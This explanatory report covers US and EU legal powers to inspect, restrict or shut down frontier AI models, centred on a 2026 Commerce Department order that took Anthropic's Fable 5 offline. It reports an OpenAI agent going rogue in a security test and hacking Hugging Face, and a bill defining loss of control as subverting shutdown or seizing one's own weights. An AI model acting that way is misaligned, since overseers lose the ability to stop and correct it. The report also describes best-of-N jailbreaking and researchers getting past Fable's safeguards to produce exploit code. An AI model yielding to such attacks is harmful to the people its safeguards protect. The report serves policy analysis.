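# Government powers to inspect, restrict and shut down dangerous AI systems

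## What does it mean to inspect, restrict or stop an AI system?

Government powers over dangerous AI systems include the legal authority to inspect a system, to make its operator change it, and to stop it temporarily or permanently. Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each law sets its own threshold of computing power, cost or revenue, so there is no agreed line between frontier models and lesser ones. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

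The question became practical in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) called the order unprecedented. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that use software tools to act over many steps with little human input) had gone rogue in a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure.

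### From the user to the data centre

People send questions to an AI model through an app such as Claude or ChatGPT, and companies' software sends them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call on another. The request goes to servers that the developer owns or rents, where chips run it through the model and send back an answer. Engineers call this step inference, which Tom's Hardware describes as "running queries through an already-trained model". The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, but users never receive a copy.

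Customers see little beyond their own prompts and the model's answers. They can stop sending prompts, and if the model works for them as an agent, they can also take away the passwords and permissions it uses. That may be the quickest way anyone has to stop a single misbehaving agent. Because the agent acts inside the customer's systems, part of its telemetry (the records a running system produces of what it did, when and with which permissions) is stored there.

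Most of the control lies at the developer's interface. The developer knows which account sent a request and can filter or refuse the request, suspend the account, or withdraw the model from everyone. Afterwards, it can see only what it has kept. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but it excludes the content of customers approved for "zero data retention". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a stricter rule from 9 June 2026, under which the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of zero-retention customers. By default, no Anthropic employee can read this material, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A tamper-proof log records each time they access it.

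Anthropic gave a reason for its data retention rule that also applies to inspectors, which is that some attacks cannot be recognised from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards, and only someone who can see the whole series will recognise the attack. Business customers disliked the rule. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from it and planned a system that would eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with monitoring for misuse. If developers keep moving in that direction, a government inspector who arrives a week after an incident may find that the developer no longer has the user's prompts.

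Many businesses get access to a model through a cloud company rather than directly from its developer. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells access to other firms' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* guide, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS alone owns and operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or prompts. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to AWS's *Data retention* guide, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not share the content with Anthropic. Customers whose settings forbid this review get an error message instead of an answer, unless Anthropic has agreed to an exemption.

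According to AWS, Amazon holds a working copy of Anthropic's model weights that Anthropic cannot access. An order addressed to the developer alone would presumably need Amazon's cooperation to reach that copy. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about the June order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that when a model runs behind an API, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. That is right as far as ordinary users are concerned, but it does not account for Amazon's copy.

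AI systems run on chips in data centres, which may belong to the developer, a cloud company or somebody else. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 300 megawatts of power and 220,000 Nvidia chips. The landlord, SpaceX, also owns the competing AI lab xAI, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) noted. A data centre's owner controls its electricity and network links. Cutting them stops everything inside at once, for harmless users as well as dangerous ones, and the developer can start again if it has capacity elsewhere. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, that whoever controls the data centre controls the application of AI. That seems too strong for Anthropic, which also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Moore himself expected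 it to have contingency plans.

Some critics doubt that any such chain of control exists. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point objected that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. This is a good objection for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. It is much weaker for hosted frontier models, since Anthropic took two of them offline worldwide within hours in June.

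### Four powers of rising force

A government that wants to act quickly needs an emergency order, a binding instruction that takes effect before a full hearing. The law authorizing the order must specify a trigger, the event or finding required before the order can be issued. It must also specify whether a challenge brings a stay, meaning that the order does not take effect while the challenge is under way. The order's demands can range from an inspection of the system to its permanent shutdown.

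Inspection is the mildest of the three demands. An inspector with black-box access can send inputs to a model and study the outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also lets the inspector examine the model's weights and internal computations. Finding out why a system misbehaved usually takes a mix of logs, internals, test versions and conversations with the staff who run it. Inspection needs a legal duty to hand over material. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's official site, lets the Commission request documentation and information from providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Orrick (2024) describes the article as covering the files that other articles of the Act oblige providers to produce. In the United States, inspection before release depends on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government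 up to 30 days' access, and, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. Inspection also needs records that still exist and a secure way for outsiders to query the system.

An order to change the system goes further. Under Article 93 in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, the Commission may request a provider to implement mitigation measures if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Broadly, that means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. For such a request to work, the developer must be able to change a model already in service, for example by tightening filters, disabling one capability or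 going back to an earlier version. Somebody must also test whether the change worked, so the power to order changes is of little use without the power to inspect.

Suspension stops a system for a time and can be reversed. The June order, which most likely rested on export-control law, is an example. It barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. To comply with a narrow order without shutting off everyone, a developer needs controls that can cut off a single account, region or function.

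Termination ends the system's operation or the right to operate it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would require companies to get government authorisation for advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or "rendered inoperative", and a company could lose its authorisation to operate. The bill remains in committee. Termination is technically the hardest of these demands to verify, because someone has to account for every copy of the weights, including copies in the cloud.

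The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a system down, but it would also require the company to preserve the weights and telemetry. The system could then be started again, so the order is closer to a suspension than the word "shutdown" suggests. The preservation rule makes sense because deleting the model would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

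### "Debug access" and "termination clause"

Discussions of these powers often refer to "debug access", meaning access deep enough to find out why a system misbehaves, and to a "termination clause", meaning any provision that lets someone end a system's operation or the right to operate it. Neither phrase appears in the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, or in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. The American bill's closest equivalents to debug access are the powers to subpoena testimony and documents and to check, by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review, that a company has obeyed an order. That check comes after the order, when the best time to diagnose the problem may have passed.

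A termination clause can appear in a statute, a licence or a contract. Article 93, for example, gives the Commission the power to request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, while the Sanders–Casar bill would make the clause a condition of a licence. A government can also write one into its contracts when it buys AI. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered work on safeguards for the state's AI purchases. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that this work included considering a "kill switch" for certain systems.

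Contracts between companies already contain such clauses, though for commercial reasons. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX for computing power could cost it up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Neither agreement can be cancelled during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. After that, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, either side may leave on 90 days' written notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts the earliest exits at roughly late April and late June 2027. Most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can be cancelled only for a serious breach that goes uncorrected. None of these terms would help in an emergency that unfolds over hours. Elon Musk has claimed a faster power, writing that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI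 harms humanity, but Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contains any such term.

### Misuse, flawed safeguards and loss of control

The appropriate power depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose that criminals use a model to run an extortion campaign. The model may be working as it does for everyone else, and the danger comes from the people using it. The natural response is then to order their accounts suspended and their logs preserved. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for this by requiring the ability to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern". Taking the whole model offline would cut off every other customer, and the criminals could try a competitor's model.

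Closing one account does not fix a flaw in the safeguards, because anyone else who knows the trick, which developers call a jailbreak, can still use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden capabilities, from narrow ones, which yield some forbidden information in specific circumstances. The appropriate order is to repair the flaw, and to suspend the system in the meantime if the possible harm is grave enough. Anthropic also argues that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, an order has to depend on how much harm a flaw makes possible rather than on its mere existence.

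Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' instructions in a way they cannot promptly stop. This can happen even if no user has done anything wrong. The authority would want inference stopped wherever the model runs, the agent's passwords revoked and the weights secured, and it could not simply trust the system's own reports. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition is wider in that it covers any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, whether or not they could easily stop it. Its examples include a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition is also narrower, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI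 Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

Some cases will involve both misuse and a flaw in the system. If a thief uses a jailbreak, for example, the authority might want the account suspended that night and the flaw repaired that week.

### The ability to stop and the right to demand it

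A government's right to require a developer to stop its model is separate from the developer's ability to do so. In June the government asserted that right by letter, and Anthropic happened to have the ability. The letter would have achieved much less if the company had needed several days to trace copies of its model and cut off its customers. A company that can easily stop its model but has no legal duty to do so decides for itself whether to stop, even though the decision affects its revenue.

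The AI Kill Switch Act separates a company's duty to be able to stop an AI system from the government's power to order it to do so. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment requiring covered companies to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order a company to use those means after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, so neither the duty nor the power is law yet.

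## What happened when Washington ordered an AI model offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was open to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 handed requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public was therefore using a model with Mythos 5's hacking ability, but could not use that ability as long as the safeguards held.

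Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. By 12 June the government knew of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes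 to comply. Anthropic's two posts about the order mention no deadline, only that it took effect immediately. The company switched both models off for all users that evening.

### Why everyone lost access

Export law defines a "foreign person" by legal status rather than location. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. If Anthropic had blocked foreign internet addresses, an Indian engineer on a work visa in California would have kept access and an American travelling in France would have lost it. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

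Anthropic could not determine a user's nationality from its account records, because hundreds of people may share one company's account. For example, Legion LegalTech, an American firm that makes tools for litigators, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and a request may not show which employee sent it. Anthropic had very little time and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so blocking all users was the safest way to comply.

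During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Mondaq (2026) presumes the company did so to comply with the order. Such records would let Anthropic block fewer users under a similar order, but it would first have to ask a great many people to prove their nationality.

### How the models came back

Talks began at once. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 15 June that Anthropic's technical staff and officials were meeting almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarises in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic could easily apply these terms because it knows which organisation each account belongs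 to. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while the public version stayed off.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

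Anthropic fixed the specific fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on the Export Administration Regulations, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*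 (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

The letter cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown finds some factual support for the military-intelligence risk in the models' reported hacking abilities. But that risk does not explain why the order applied to all foreigners, including Canadian programmers, when the provision concerns the intelligence services of listed countries.

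To apply the order to foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. The order's legality therefore depends heavily on what a foreign user of Fable 5 receives.

Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and giving a foreign engineer a copy would probably count as a release. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already put the weights of advanced models under export control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office, but Commerce announced on 13 May that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Lutnick did not rely on the rule a year later. A control on weights would not have covered Fable's users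 anyway, since they never receive the weights, but it would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A better argument for restricting users is that some of the model's answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein reasons that if Fable 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, that answer might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models without specifying any kind of answer or identifying the controlled items they would help someone build. Most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with such items, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not hold back the dangerous answers, which the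 two sides disputed.

The remaining theory, that remote use of the model is itself an export, has the weakest support, and the shutdown depended on it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is probably that remote use allows distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility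 of laborious copying does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with a model one.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives had already tried to close this gap. Export controls traditionally did not cover foreign use of American computing over the internet, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for such access. On 17 November, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had not yet passed it.

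Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it used in June, since Congress would be unlikely to grant a power that already existed. The bill is some evidence of this, but one chamber's vote does not settle what an older statute means, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt. It is also unclear whether the bill would have authorised the Fable order. Commerce would first have to establish that a model is a controlled item. According to Rozenshtein, the bill also deals with access from abroad, whereas the order extended to foreigners living in the United States.

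BIS has since acted on chips without waiting for the Senate. An interim rule released on 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also finally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The interim rule regulates chips and the data centres that run them, so it lends little support to the idea that using a model is an export.

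Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but its customer Legion filed a case in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop. Legion could still argue that the case matters because the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but no court appears to have tested the legal theory behind the order.

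### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said a trusted partner had shown that it could bypass Fable's safeguards, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety.

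Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, in a post that also gave the results of its own tests. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

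If those results are right, they badly weaken the case for the order, because there is little point in keeping a capability from Chinese military intelligence when a Chinese model already has it. But Anthropic was testing its own product's defence, and its results concern the examples in Amazon's report, so they cannot show how far a skilled attacker might have taken the same technique. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos, but the government has not published an evaluation that outsiders could use to check this.

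Security professionals mostly sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane; the Atlantic Council counts more than a hundred signatories. The signatories know what defenders do with such models every day, so they can judge well whether the demonstrated behaviour was routine, but they would be less able to judge any classified evidence.

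House members later questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the evidence at a hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the government has not publicly made that argument.

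Much else stayed secret. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, when it first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and who would decide whether to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies. Kessler answered at the hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments under the settlement are also undisclosed.

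### The wrong tool, or the last resort?

Critics of the order included both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Many, like Anthropic itself, accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model but objected to how this was done. Anthropic and its competitors had no public standard for what would get a model banned. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Customers had no part in the settlement, although some had built products on Fable 5.

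The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but it shows why a published finding would have been useful to the government as well as to Anthropic.

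The Atlantic Council also argues that export controls suit defined uses, such as weapons development, but work poorly for withdrawing a service from a whole class of people. The settlement supports this. According to Sacks, the administration wanted a flaw repaired, but a licence requirement for foreigners does not directly order a repair. An American criminal could have exploited the same flaw without breaching the order. The order worked as leverage, and what Anthropic agreed to in return had almost nothing to do with nationality.

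A senior White House official defended the order to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". This defence has some merit. Just Security observed that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have had no tool except one-off private directives, and an official who believed that a cyber weapon was in public hands could not have waited for Congress. But the defence holds only if Anthropic refused a clear request. Anthropic mentions no such request in either post, and the government has not published a record of one. A few hours is also a short time to exhaust the alternatives, unless the evidence showed that harm was imminent.

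Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June executive order. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

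## What else can American authorities do under existing law and contracts?

The June order took Fable 5 offline by treating the use of a model as an export, a theory that no court appears to have tested. Federal officials can also use other statutes, though Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. They can negotiate with developers or stop buying from them, and states have begun to use their own laws.

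### Why a president needs a statute

A president cannot order a company to stop a model just because the danger seems urgent. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the Court found that neither authorized the seizure.

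Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's claim to power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies its wishes. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947, so Jackson put Truman's claim in the weakest category. A president who shut down an AI model without any statute would probably be in the doubtful category, since Congress has neither granted nor refused such a power.

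The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gave Truman a procedure for taking property, but the government told the Court that it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let the procedure lapse in 1953.

### The Defense Production Act

The remaining parts of the DPA mostly help the government get things made. Title I lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Title III allows loans, grants and guarantees. Title VII comes closest to an inspection power. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect any person's records, premises and property, as far as administering or enforcing the act requires.

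President Biden used the DPA in 2023 to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on their safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. A new president could issue another, and an official could serve a subpoena within a day, but if a company refused to comply, the government would have to go to court.

The act does not expressly give the government power to stop a model. A president might try to use Title I to allocate a data centre's computing to defence work, so that a dangerous model had no computers there to run on. That would stretch the law considerably, because Congress put limits on using Title I to control the general distribution of goods in the civilian market. The developer might also be able to run the model on computers elsewhere.

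In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to obtain an AI system rather than shut one down. He warned Anthropic that his department might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its usual restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The text of Title I supports compelled supply better than it supports a shutdown, but it is uncertain whether Title I can also require a company to remove its product's safeguards.

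Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so an order given in December 2026 would depend on a later extension.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Most American economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. He can then "nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and demand records of those transactions. IEEPA is one of the fastest powers available because an order can take effect as soon as he signs it.

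It would work best against a foreign developer selling its model in the United States, or against a foreign hacking group using an American model. If an American company lost control of its own model in a Californian data centre, the government could argue that foreigners have an interest in the company's property, because large AI developers have foreign investors. But the government would still have to show that the threat came substantially from abroad.

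IEEPA also has an exception for "information or informational materials", in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok. Much of what a chatbot produces is text, so its developer would have a serious argument that the exception protects the chatbot too. The argument is weaker for an agent that breaks into computers, since an intrusion is more than an exchange of information.

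### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It can require a developer to produce documents, written answers and testimony through a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The company normally has up to 20 days to ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC needs a court order to enforce it. Investigators could get logs and incident reports this way, but probably not in the first hours of an emergency.

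The FTC must go to a federal judge to stop a practice quickly. It may seek a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A judge can grant a restraining order within a day or so if the evidence is ready. Such an order could in principle require the company to change or suspend a model.

Past settlements went at least that far. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. But both companies settled after long investigations, so neither case is a precedent for an overnight shutdown.

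The FTC would have most trouble showing that it had legal grounds to act. A developer that exaggerated its safeguards may have deceived its customers. But if the developer described its safeguards honestly and still lost control of an agent, it has deceived nobody, and the FTC would have to argue, while the agent was still running, that the developer's practices were unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it.

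### Review before release

In May 2026 the administration was considering a system that would let it see new frontier models before the public did. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president had no authority to make developers take part. They thought courts would reject a review system based on IEEPA or on the emergency powers over communications networks in the Communications Act of 1934, because both would require strained readings. In their view, Title VII of the DPA exists to help officials find weak points in defence supply chains, and demanding a commercial model with little connection to a particular defence effort does not fit that purpose.

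This argument is convincing against a standing system of compulsory review, but less so against a single demand for information from a company whose model the military uses, because the DPA's wording on inspection is broad and the link to defence would be much closer. Ball and Frazier also did not consider export controls, which Commerce used five weeks later. Kessler's warning to the industry made clear that these controls give developers a reason to agree to a review.

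CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already examines models with their developers' consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Ball and Frazier proposed building on this with a test two or three weeks before each launch. If CAISI found that a model threatened critical infrastructure, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". If the CISA head decided that it was, a fund would become available to help local governments, companies and others look for weaknesses and strengthen their defences, but the model's launch would not be delayed.

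The 30-day reviews under the June executive order also depend on consent. The order provided for benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Mondaq cited reports that officials had gone beyond reviews and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. Such a request can work well when the company wants to stay on good terms with the government, but officials can't enforce it if the company refuses.

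The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord might still have some indirect legal effect. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises about privacy as deception, and it could try the same argument against a developer that advertised its commitments under the Accord and ignored them. Such a case would punish the developer for a false statement, probably long after the event.

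### What a customer can stop

The federal government is also a large customer. Its standard clause for commercial purchases lets it end a contract "for its sole convenience", after which the contractor must "immediately stop all work hereunder". The official does not have to show that the supplier did anything wrong or ask a judge first, but the government must pay for the work already done. The government can use this power quickly, but it stops only the work under that contract.

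Cloud companies have a comparable power over the businesses that rent their computers. AWS's standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if the customer's activity poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else. If an agent running on AWS attacked a hospital, Amazon could cut it off much faster than officials could draft an order. But large AI developers negotiate their own terms, and the government is not a party to these agreements. It can ask Amazon to act, but Amazon would then have to decide whether to cut off a major customer and, in Anthropic's case, a company it has invested in.

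### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far the government has tried to stretch its power as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

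Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for non-military work. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

A difference between the statutes decided much of the litigation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

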